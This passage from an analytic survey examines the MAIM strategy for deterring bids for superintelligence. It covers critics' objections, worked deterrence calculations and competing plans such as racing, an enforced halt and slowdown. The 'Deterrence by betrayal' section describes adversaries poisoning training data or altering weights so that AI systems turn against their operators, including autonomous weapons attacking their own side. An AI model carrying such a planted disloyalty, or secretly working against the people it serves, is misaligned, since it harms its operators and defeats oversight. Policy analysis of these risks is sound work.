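Hendrycks and colleagues expected that states would have to manage the standoff deliberately, as the superpowers came to do with nuclear deterrence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a side that was safe from retaliation might have been tempted to attack. The paper likewise recommends that states agree not to fortify their largest AI data centres, since even a rumour of such work could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was under way.

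States also have to know which activities would provoke sabotage. The clearest threshold in the paper is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja thought would justify disruption. They considered "AGI" too vague a threshold, but did not think every threshold had to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed that states start with somewhat ambiguous limits and clarify them through regular talks.

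The recursion threshold is easier to state than to observe, because companies already use AI to help with research and the human share of the work can shrink gradually. From outside, a building might look the same and use the same amount of electricity before and after the last engineer stopped making decisions.

A more concrete measure is remote siting, which means building large data centres and their power supplies far from cities so that an attack on them would harm fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Hendrycks told Frazier that it comes from the nuclear idea of city avoidance, under which each side aims its weapons at military bases rather than populations. Because an attacker would have less to fear from killing civilians, remote siting could make the threat of an attack more believable, but it could also make an attack more likely.

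Inspection would let states learn about each other's projects without relying only on spies. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. Most data centres run ordinary services for businesses and consumers, and inspectors could help a worried government distinguish these from a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to let inspectors in, because a country that can prove its project is harmless is less likely to have it sabotaged.

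An inspector who sees enough to judge a project may also see its secrets, so the paper suggests that AI systems could do some of the inspection. An AI verifier would examine the code and activity at a site and report only whether the operators were following the rules. The operators could then delete it. Hendrycks and colleagues called this speculative. Both sides would have to trust the verifier, its makers and the computer it runs on, and a state that planned to cheat would have good reason to tamper with it.

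The most cooperative measure is an off-switch that states would hold jointly. They could use it to halt a dangerous project without attacking it, so enforcement need not be mistaken for the start of a war. But if one rival could press the switch alone, it would have a weapon against the other country's economy, and if the project's owner had to agree, an owner determined to continue could refuse. A workable version would probably need a rule for shared decisions and a narrow definition of what the switch can turn off.

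These measures require very different amounts of trust. A country can move its data centres or improve its intelligence work on its own. Talks about thresholds need only a willing partner, but inspections and joint off-switches would need detailed agreements of a kind the United States and China did not have in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja thought deterrence would lead towards such agreements, because few governments would accept limits on AI unless they could detect and stop violations.

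### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks told Frazier that he used the name largely to allude to mutual assured destruction (MAD) and that the two ideas differed in many ways. Hendrycks and Khoja later called the parallel "pedagogical" and based their case on features of AI instead.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
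| Threatened response | Destruction of the attacker | Sabotage of the project |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to remain possible | Retaliation by weapons that survive the attack | Detection and sabotage of the project |
| Warning sign | A missile launch or explosion | Progress in research, which may be hard to interpret |
| Need to know who acted | High, because retaliation needs a target | Lower, because a project can fail without anyone knowing who stopped it |
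| Destabilising defence | Protection against missiles | Hardened or secret AI projects |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states have better arrangements |

The most important difference is the timing. Under MAD, a country can wait until someone attacks it and still punish the attacker. A country that waits until its rival has a working superintelligence may have no response left. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to make this point. In its nuclear case, an attack becomes worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

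V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation and I is a cost that the attacker pays either way. If retaliation is nearly certain, π is close to zero and V* becomes enormous. With D at 1,000, I at zero and π at 1%, winning would have to be worth 99,000. In the race to AGI, the same analysis finds no credible second strike, because a successful leader would dominate everyone else completely. It concludes that deterrence fails. MAIM tries to avoid this problem by placing the threat before the leader succeeds.

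Hendrycks and Khoja therefore thought that efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which states have sabotaged and attacked, were a closer parallel than nuclear retaliation. The comparison is useful, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. MAIM would require the United States and China, which both have nuclear arsenals, to threaten each other's most valuable technology.

MAIM also differs from MAD in the purpose of its threat. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gains from an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. MAD deters by punishment, while MAIM deters mostly by denial, though the builder also loses its investment. Hendrycks and Schmidt sometimes blurred this distinction in their public writing, as when they wrote in Time that a destabilising AI project should "provoke retaliation".

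Robert Wright, a journalist who interviewed Hendrycks when the paper came out, objected that the rules of MAIM are fuzzier than those of MAD. He worried in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* that a country might not realise how threatening its actions looked to its rival.

### How likely sabotage must be to deter a bid

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the standoff depends on detection. The calculation does not come from *Superintelligence Strategy*.

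Let G be a state's expected gain from a bid that nobody disturbs, C its loss if a rival sabotages the bid, and q the chance that sabotage succeeds. The bid is worth (1 − q)G − qC on average. If holding back is worth zero, the state should hold back when this value is negative, which happens when

q > G / (G + C).

Suppose a successful bid gains 30 (G) and a sabotaged one loses 20 (C). The threat of sabotage deters the bid if the overall chance of sabotage, q, exceeds G/(G + C), which is 0.6. If a rival has a 0.8 chance of detecting the project and a 0.9 chance of stopping it once detected, q is 0.72. The bid is then worth −6 on average, so the threat deters it. If the chance of detection falls to 0.3, q is only 0.27 and the bid is worth 16.5, so the threat no longer works, even though the rival is just as able to stop a project it detects. With a 0.9 chance of stopping a detected project,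 the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds for the threat to work.

A rival also has to be willing to act. Suppose the state in the example thinks that if its rival detects the project, there is a one-in-four chance the rival will not act. Then q falls from 0.72 to 0.54, which is below the threshold. Clear statements about the escalation ladder are meant to reduce this doubt.

More countries can make deterrence stronger. If two rivals each have an independent 0.4 chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.64, so together they can deter a project that neither could deter alone. But each might wait for the other to take the risk.

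The same formula shows why MAD can deter an attacker even when retaliation is unlikely. If C is 2,970 instead of 20, as it might be when the penalty is nuclear destruction, the threshold falls to 1%. Sabotage does the builder much less harm, so it must be much more likely to succeed in order to deter. A larger prize raises the threshold. If G rises to 100 while C stays at 20, the threshold is about 83%, and even the well-informed rival fails to deter the builder.

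This creates a difficulty for anyone who tells governments that superintelligence would bring total dominance, because leaders who believe it will put a higher value on G and take greater risks to get it. Warnings about loss of control lower G, which accounts for the chance that an undisturbed project ends in disaster. If they cut G to 5, the threshold falls to 0.2 and even a rival with poor detection can deter the bid.

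The calculation also assumes that states which hold back are safe. A state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less reason to hold back. Suppose it faces a 40% chance of losing the same 20 to mistaken sabotage even if it runs only ordinary AI services. Holding back is then worth −8, and the threshold for deterring a bid rises to 0.76, so the well-informed rival's 0.72 is no longer enough. Inspections therefore help both to find dangerous projects and to protect harmless ones.

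Real governments do not know these numbers and may not weigh gains and losses so evenly. A leader who thinks a rival is about to win may take a bad gamble rather than accept defeat. Holding back then has a negative payoff, so a threat that looked strong enough to deter the leader may fail.

### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend MAIM to last for decades or propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. In their conclusion, they hoped that states which avoided a reckless race would grow rich from more ordinary uses of AI. Leaders with more to gain from trade might then want better relations with their rivals. During this détente, states could jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion that could eventually produce superintelligence, accepting only low risks and agreeing in advance how to share the benefits.

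So in the final stage of the plan, many countries would do together what would justify sabotage if one country did it alone. Joint supervision would reduce the fear that one of them will dominate the rest, but it would not by itself prevent loss of control, so the proposed recursion also has to be slow. Hendrycks told Frazier that such a project would come "much later on".

The plan depends on how long large AI projects remain visible and vulnerable. If researchers learn to build superintelligence with much less computing power, a state might hide the work in an ordinary data centre. Better defences against hackers could also weaken the threat of sabotage before states reach a détente. Hendrycks and Khoja thought that verification could eventually supplement espionage and sabotage as a basis for deterrence. States would have to develop it while they were still rivals, and the countries furthest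 ahead would have to give up the chance to build superintelligence alone.

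## Objections to mutual sabotage and the authors' replies

Defence analysts began to question the strategy within about a week. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that threats of sabotage would be neither credible nor safe to rely on. They wrote for RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published in April, David Abecassis checked MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, but the views in it are his own. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and found all of them missing or doubtful for AI.

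Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who does technical and policy research at CAIS, replied in September in *AI Frontiers*, an online magazine that CAIS funds and Hendrycks edits. A month earlier, the magazine had published a critique by Jason Ross Arnold, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

Wildeford and Delaney supported much of what *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed on nonproliferation and competitiveness, and Abecassis agreed that states would not sit idle while a rival built superintelligence. But all three doubted that threats of sabotage would stop the rival or keep the peace.

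### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it notices the project. Hendrycks had argued that satellites and spies would give enough warning, because frontier AI needs huge data centres. Arnold thought that data centres, chips and computing power alone were poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much and do not show up in satellite images.

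His example was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built with much less money and hardware than American developers used, partly thanks to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

A state could mistake a harmless project for a threat or miss a real advance. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might take this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. If a Chinese laboratory discovered a much better model design, American spies might miss it. False alarms could be common even if analysts were usually right. Suppose a rival has 100 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance, and analysts classify 90% of each kind correctly. They will probably flag the dangerous project, but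 they will also flag about ten harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be real.

Arnold also expected a leading state to spread false information that understated its progress. Abecassis added that developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign spy who reads a developer's internal forecasts may therefore learn little about what the model will be able to do.

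Abecassis also argued that the strategy was circular. Hendrycks and colleagues had said that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But the threat works only if states can tell when a rival has crossed the line, and they may need inspections for that. The only way out Abecassis saw was to threaten targets outside dangerous AI projects until the rival let inspectors in, which he compared to blackmail.

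Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but said this was true of any race to superintelligence. They also pointed out that security at most AI companies was lax and that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's technology. Delaney, who reviewed the debate in December 2025, thought American security was probably too weak to stop China from following technical work inside US projects. He expected China to have more trouble predicting what the technology would lead to.

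Ordinary espionage offers a way out of the circular problem, since a state can use what its spies find to press for inspections. The reply is less convincing on stability, because a government that cannot tell a bid for dominance from a commercial project may attack the commercial project by mistake. The harm to the victim is much the same whether MAIM or the race in general caused the mistake.

Arnold's example of R1 is also a weak one. With R1, a company that was behind nearly caught up at low cost. A recursion that ran tens of thousands of automated AI researchers would need a great many chips, at least with current methods, so a rival would be more likely to notice it. The objection is most serious if a future breakthrough makes large data centres unnecessary.

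### What would trigger an attack

Even with good intelligence, a government has to decide which discovery would justify sabotage. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but Wildeford and Delaney feared that a state might approach superintelligence through what strategists call salami slicing, taking many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks proposed intelligence recursion as a red line. He said that it would probably take months and that a rival could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis thought that a rival who waited for recursion to begin would react far too late. A company might use AI programmers for ordinary software one month and to design their own successors the next, and he thought the recursion could be over in days or weeks.

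An earlier line would be hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. States that forbade models capable of such research would also forbid much commercial progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argued that deterrence does not need exact limits, since courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour without listing every unreasonable act. They considered tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, especially fragile.

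Delaney gave this argument some support in his review. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets or drones, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would respond. However, both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, and the pilot can turn back. A company that gradually automates its research may not itself know when it has crossed a line. Legal standards also have judges to interpret them, whereas each state would interpret MAIM's limits for itself.

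Nobody has observed a recursion, so neither side can use experience to support its estimate of how fast one would be. Hendrycks and Khoja added that if recursion proved too fast, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits. This brings them closer to Abecassis, who wanted to draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor both much more easily than research, though he accepted that such limits would delay some of AI's benefits. The two sides still disagree about how much ordinary AI development states should give up to get a limit they can check.

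### Whether sabotage would stop a project or delay it

Abecassis reviewed the main forms of sabotage and expected most of them only to slow a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy. Malicious software can destroy equipment, but even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites and owners, and operators could cut the power before the damage got very far.

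Wildeford and Delaney added that a country can rebuild its data centres, move training to another site or split it among several. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeated the RAND team's view that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, offer a little evidence on whether sabotage would stop AI development. In the two that Abecassis described, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development. He called this a limited sample, and the outcome also depends on how much damage the organisers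 let an attack do.

Rehman and colleagues objected that, even if sabotage works, a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is much the same as what it would lose by defying the threat. It may as well continue. In the earlier calculation, C is then zero, and sabotage would deter only if it were certain. The objection is strongest for a state that has already built its data centres. A state that has not started building can still save the money by holding back, so the threat should work better early on.

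Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state would have to divert money from research to protection. If rivals reserved their most severe threats for a recursion, the state might choose a less dangerous method. If it fortified its sites and refused to talk, its rivals would know what it intended and could justify stronger measures. They also thought powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

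This defence is more modest than the claim that no power will dare to bid for dominance. It may still be enough, depending on the size of the leader's advantage. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If sabotage set the American projects back six months while Chinese work continued undisturbed, the lead would disappear. If both lost six months, as tends to happen in the exercises, the gap would stay the same, but there would be more time for safety research and negotiation. During a recursion, however, a few undisturbed weeks might give one side a lead that later attacks could not undo.

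Delaney suggested that rebuilding would not repair a loss of trust. If China inserted hidden malicious code into American models, or merely said that it had, the United States might not trust those models enough for military use.

### Whether a state would attack a nuclear power

Fear of retaliation could stop a state from carrying out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney pointed to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

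Hendrycks and Khoja had cited similar American warnings as a vague threat that works. The example supports deterrence in general, but it counts against mutual sabotage. If such warnings protect the power grid, they may also protect American data centres from sabotage, at least if the government treats those as critical infrastructure.

The attacks that states could most credibly threaten would also do the least damage. States already hack one another, so a cyberattack on a training run is plausible, but the developers might recover in weeks. A missile strike would do more damage, but the threat is harder to believe because a strike might start a war. Abecassis expected states to find that threatening AI projects was too weak a deterrent and to threaten other targets as well. They would then be relying on punishment, which he considered more likely to escalate.

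Governments also treat AI training as normal business, while bombing a data centre would seem outrageous. Rehman and colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence. They expected opinion to change once officials understood superintelligence, and noted that MAD would also have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. That may happen, but people accepted MAD after seeing what nuclear weapons could do, whereas MAIM would require governments to act before seeing a superintelligence.

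Wildeford and Delaney also questioned whether superintelligence would bring dominance. Progress might stay gradual enough for China to remain close behind, or China might steal the best American models. Either side might also protect its nuclear forces well enough to still be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Theft might prevent that by narrowing the gap, but Delaney noted that China has less computing power and might not compete even if it had the same models.

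Chinese leaders will not risk a war over American AI unless they consider it a threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assumed that Chinese analysts were as alert to this possibility as American ones. But Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports on Chinese official thinking, experts there do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney added that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

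There are also signs that China could come to see commercial AI as a threat. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers treated the abilities of private firms as an extension of American state power. Officials who think this way might see an American company's project as a bid for dominance by the US government.

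The United States did not have a settled position either. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, called for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, and described the lack of one as a significant gap. It suggested responding with economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, under a detailed internal plan and a deliberately less specific public one. The vague public plan fits what Hendrycks and Khoja said about red lines. But the proposed strategy is meant to protect American projects, whereas under MAIM the United States would leave its largest projects open to disruption.

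Delaney tried to put a number on the whole argument. He thought there was a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives

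0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Someone who put each step at 80% would get about 51%, so fairly small disagreements lead to very different forecasts. The second step also requires actual attacks, so the figure seems to leave out cases in which the United States never tries to race because it expects to be stopped, the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues want most.

Delaney made his estimates for a world where China and the United States might still be at peace. He noted that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Sabotage would then be more likely, but as part of a war rather than a way to prevent one.

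### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of Wildeford and Delaney's criticism depends on the comparison with MAD. They argued that nuclear deterrence works because countries can see an attack coming, know who launched it and retaliate with weapons that survive it. Both sides understand this, and the weapons do not act on their own. With AI, a state might not know what a rival has built or who sabotaged its own project, and it might lose control of the technology.

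Hendrycks and Khoja thought this was the wrong standard because MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who was responsible. They added that MAD had succeeded even though its assumptions did not always hold.

They were right about retaliation, and right about attribution except where an attack is meant as a warning. But several features on Wildeford and Delaney's list also matter for prevention. A state that wants to stop a project has to detect it, damage it badly enough and convince its rival that it will do so. Prevention may need better information than retaliation, because the attacker has to judge what a project will become instead of responding to something that has already happened.

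Mazarr's deeper objection was that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD by building first strikes into the system. A Cold War government that received a false warning could wait for better information and still retaliate, but under MAIM a state that waits may lose its only chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja had already acknowledged this difference when they described MAIM as preemption, but they do not show in their reply how states could make waiting as safe as it was under MAD.

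Their preferred parallel, the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, shows that states will use sabotage and force against a technology they fear. But a country that has to keep attacking has not deterred its rival, so the Iranian case is better evidence that sabotage can delay a programme than that it can produce a stable standoff. MAD's record over several decades is not evidence for MAIM if the two work so differently.

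### Pressure to strike first or hide

If waiting is dangerous, a frightened government may attack early. Arnold described how each side might reason: if our rival thinks we are close to superintelligence, it will attack us, so we should attack it first. The rival can work this out too, which gives it another reason to hurry. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

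A state building superintelligence has reasons to hurry, because a finished system might be able to block any attack. It also has reasons to hide its work, move it underground or spread false information. Wildeford and Delaney thought the United States might do this as a strategy. It could promise massive retaliation for any attack, harden its data centres and make it difficult for China to judge how far American projects had advanced. They called this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements on limits.

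Hendrycks and Khoja said the critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence. They expected poor information and fear of sudden breakthroughs to push states towards early attacks with or without MAIM. They accepted that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They said escalation ladders, talks and inspections would make the situation more orderly.

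The strength of this reply depends on what states would do without MAIM. Shared expectations are clearly better than none if states would attack each other's projects anyway. But if most officials do not currently think in terms of such attacks, teaching them the doctrine could create the danger it is supposed to manage. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the chance of preventive war vary dramatically, and they place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme among the authors they cite.

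States could also hold talks and allow inspections without threatening sabotage, though Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that they would. But fear of attack gives a government a reason to hide its data centres as well as a reason to open them to inspectors.

Some of the critics have since proposed strategies that would give states less reason to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and through many small advances, so he thinks a sudden grab for total power is unlikely. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch its rivals closely, avoid falling far behind and prepare its whole society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mueller, another of the original RAND critics, proposes a related plan with Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing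 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

These plans conflict with MAIM over the protection of data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can hope to destroy it in a surprise attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening an AI project as a possible sign of a bid for dominance. If the United States adopted Mazarr's plan while China followed the reasoning behind MAIM, the American precautions could provoke a Chinese attack.

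Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use AI to destroy them as independent powers. They criticise Hendrycks and Khoja, who claim that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, for not considering how a state might earn that trust. They also explain that earning it would be difficult, because a promise is credible only if the country would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. American leaders today might fear for their reputation if they broke a promise, but a country that could dominate the world would have much less reason to care what others thought. Its leaders might also change, or the same leaders might become more aggressive once they had that power.

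The United States could try to make its own aggression difficult as well as damaging to itself. One proposal is to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the specification for an AI model's behavior. Patell and Guest concede that it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would become dominant. But a rival that is unsure whether dominance is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, needs only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse choice. If the rival expects to catch up, the reassurance may not have to last forever. Delaney was more doubtful that any promise made beforehand could bind a country once it had overwhelming power.

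### Deterrence by betrayal

In May 2026 CAIS published a paper on a different kind of sabotage, in which an adversary would try to turn an AI system against the people who built it or use it. If leaders believed this could happen, they might be more careful about relying on AI. The CAIS newsletter issue *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use* summarises the idea and presents it as a complement to *Superintelligence Strategy*.

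An adversary could make an AI disloyal by putting text, images or code online with subtle patterns that influence a model's behaviour. Developers train their models on a large part of the internet, so they might collect the poisoned material without noticing. Hackers could also break in and alter the model weights directly. In the worst case, an army's autonomous weapons might suddenly attack its own side. Companies would have a reason to hesitate before automating their research, because a disloyal AI might pass its disloyalty on to the next generation.

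A state could avoid some of the objections to MAIM by planting poisoned data in advance. This would not require missiles or detecting the start of a recursion. Developers who returned to an earlier copy of the model might find that it had learned from the same data.

But it would be hard to control. Poisoned material on the open internet could affect any developer who collected it, including developers in the country that planted it. The saboteur could not easily withdraw it after a rival agreed to stop a dangerous project, so the rival would gain less by complying. CAIS also lists AI companies and displaced software engineers among those who might want to cause a betrayal, and a treaty between governments would not bind them. An AI that secretly works against its operators is also very close to the loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

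The proposal is also in tension with the Center's earlier research. In its 2022 trojan competition, CAIS rewarded people for finding hidden behaviours in AI models. Deterrence by betrayal works only as long as developers cannot reliably find or prevent such behaviours, so progress on one of the first problems CAIS asked academics to solve would weaken the threat.

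## Deterrence or winning the race

Some writers who share Hendrycks's fear of superintelligence want the United States and its allies to build it first. Others want every country to stop, or to slow down together. They disagree about how far ahead the United States is, how China would react, how hard a superintelligence would be to align, and what a leading country should do with its lead.

### The strategies Hendrycks and colleagues rejected

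Before presenting their own plan, Hendrycks and colleagues rejected three others: a hands-off strategy, a voluntary moratorium and a monopoly. The hands-off strategy places no government restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters oppose compulsory tests because they might slow American companies and let China win. They would sell chips to anyone who can pay and want American companies to keep publishing model weights, since they think AI helps defenders more than attackers.

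Hendrycks and colleagues thought the opposite was true in biology and critical infrastructure. A new virus can spread long before anyone develops a cure. Operators of power grids and water plants often leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot shut the system down or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw. Software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

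The hands-off view had powerful supporters in 2026. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) counts David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among a "tech right" that wants American dominance in AI and fears that regulation would help China catch up.

Under a voluntary moratorium, the great powers would stop developing AI, either immediately or when tests found a dangerous ability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that militaries want such abilities, so a test result that alarms safety researchers may encourage generals to continue. Without a way to verify a halt, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. This is a good objection to an unenforced halt, but a weaker one to a halt backed by inspections and penalties, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wanted for other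 limits on AI.

Under the monopoly strategy, a single project would control advanced AI. It could be international, like the physics laboratory CERN or the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Hendrycks and colleagues thought policymakers were less interested in an international project than in an American one.

### The case against an American Manhattan Project

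In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a project, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. AI and data-centre companies would get multi-year contracts, and their supplies would get the highest national priority. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what Hendrycks calls superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues took the program's purpose to be world dominance, though the recommendation doesn't mention it.

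*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scenario in which the US government sends AI chips to a compound in the desert and staffs it with top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. For the same reasons that underlie MAIM, the paper expects China to detect the compound and act against it. It warns that conflict could escalate even if the American project outpaced China, escaped sabotage and kept control of its AI.

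The Manhattan Project did not face this problem. Soviet spies knew about the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union was an American ally against Germany and had no way to stop the work in New Mexico.

A race could also make officials accept more danger. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that leaders in an AI race might tolerate a 10% risk of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, if they thought they would otherwise lose.

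Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that companies were already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects", which complicates their case. If China would attack a government project to build superintelligence, it has a similar reason to attack a company's. If it would tolerate the company's project but not the government's, then government ownership or an official declaration of intent may provoke sabotage, rather than the technology. A government could then avoid provoking China by leaving the work to companies, but the danger of losing control would remain.

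### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the fullest case for winning the race in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that automated research might then fit a decade of progress into a year or less. Hendrycks and colleagues later described much the same process, but Aschenbrenner concluded that the American government would have to get involved and that the free world had to win the race.

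He thought the United States was ahead but could easily lose its lead, because American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them. He expected China to make an all-out effort once it understood the stakes. He considered alignment solvable, but feared that researchers would fail if they had to rush. With a lead of only a month or two, a country might not dare to pause and fix a problem, as it could with a lead of one or two years. He hoped that once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

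In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead, which might be temporary, to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to fight a stronger opponent. The essay is mainly about what AI could do for health, prosperity and democracy if all goes well, so it does not argue that alignment would be easy.

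The Commission's recommendation sets no target for the size of the lead, does not discuss how China might respond and includes no safety conditions. It makes sense only if coming second would be worse than the dangers of hurrying.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted the race to end in a bargain, so neither was simply asking for a permanent monopoly. But as Patell and Guest noted, an overwhelmingly strong country has little to lose by breaking its promises, so China might prefer to act while it still could.

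The American lead also looks shorter than Aschenbrenner wanted. Amodei estimated that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on his proposals. Such a lead may be too short to solve a hard alignment problem, but it could still alarm China if automated research can turn it into dominance.

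### An enforced halt

MIRI's leaders think it makes no difference who wins the race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. If they are right, a lead is useful only for persuading others to negotiate, and China has as much reason to stop as the United States.

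In November 2025, MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047 and about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. Members would monitor large groups of chips and restrict research that could get around the limit. They could also take action against a country that defied it, with force as a last resort.

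MIRI and Hendrycks both rely on coercion. Under MIRI's plan, states would first agree on a training limit and inspections, whereas MAIM can begin without agreement on either. The main weakness of MIRI's plan is how much states would have to give up. Developers passed the limit of 10²⁴ operations years ago, so governments would have to forbid them from training new models much less powerful than those people already use. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is near, or that it would be so deadly, have little reason to accept this.

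### A negotiated slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered in July 2026, argues for a negotiated slowdown. It was written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, illustrates what can go wrong in a race. In one ending, an American company is only months ahead of China when it finds evidence that its best AI is misaligned. The company keeps using the AI because it fears losing its lead if it slows down to work on safety, and humans lose control.

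Amodei also came to support slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought that current models could teach researchers a great deal and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

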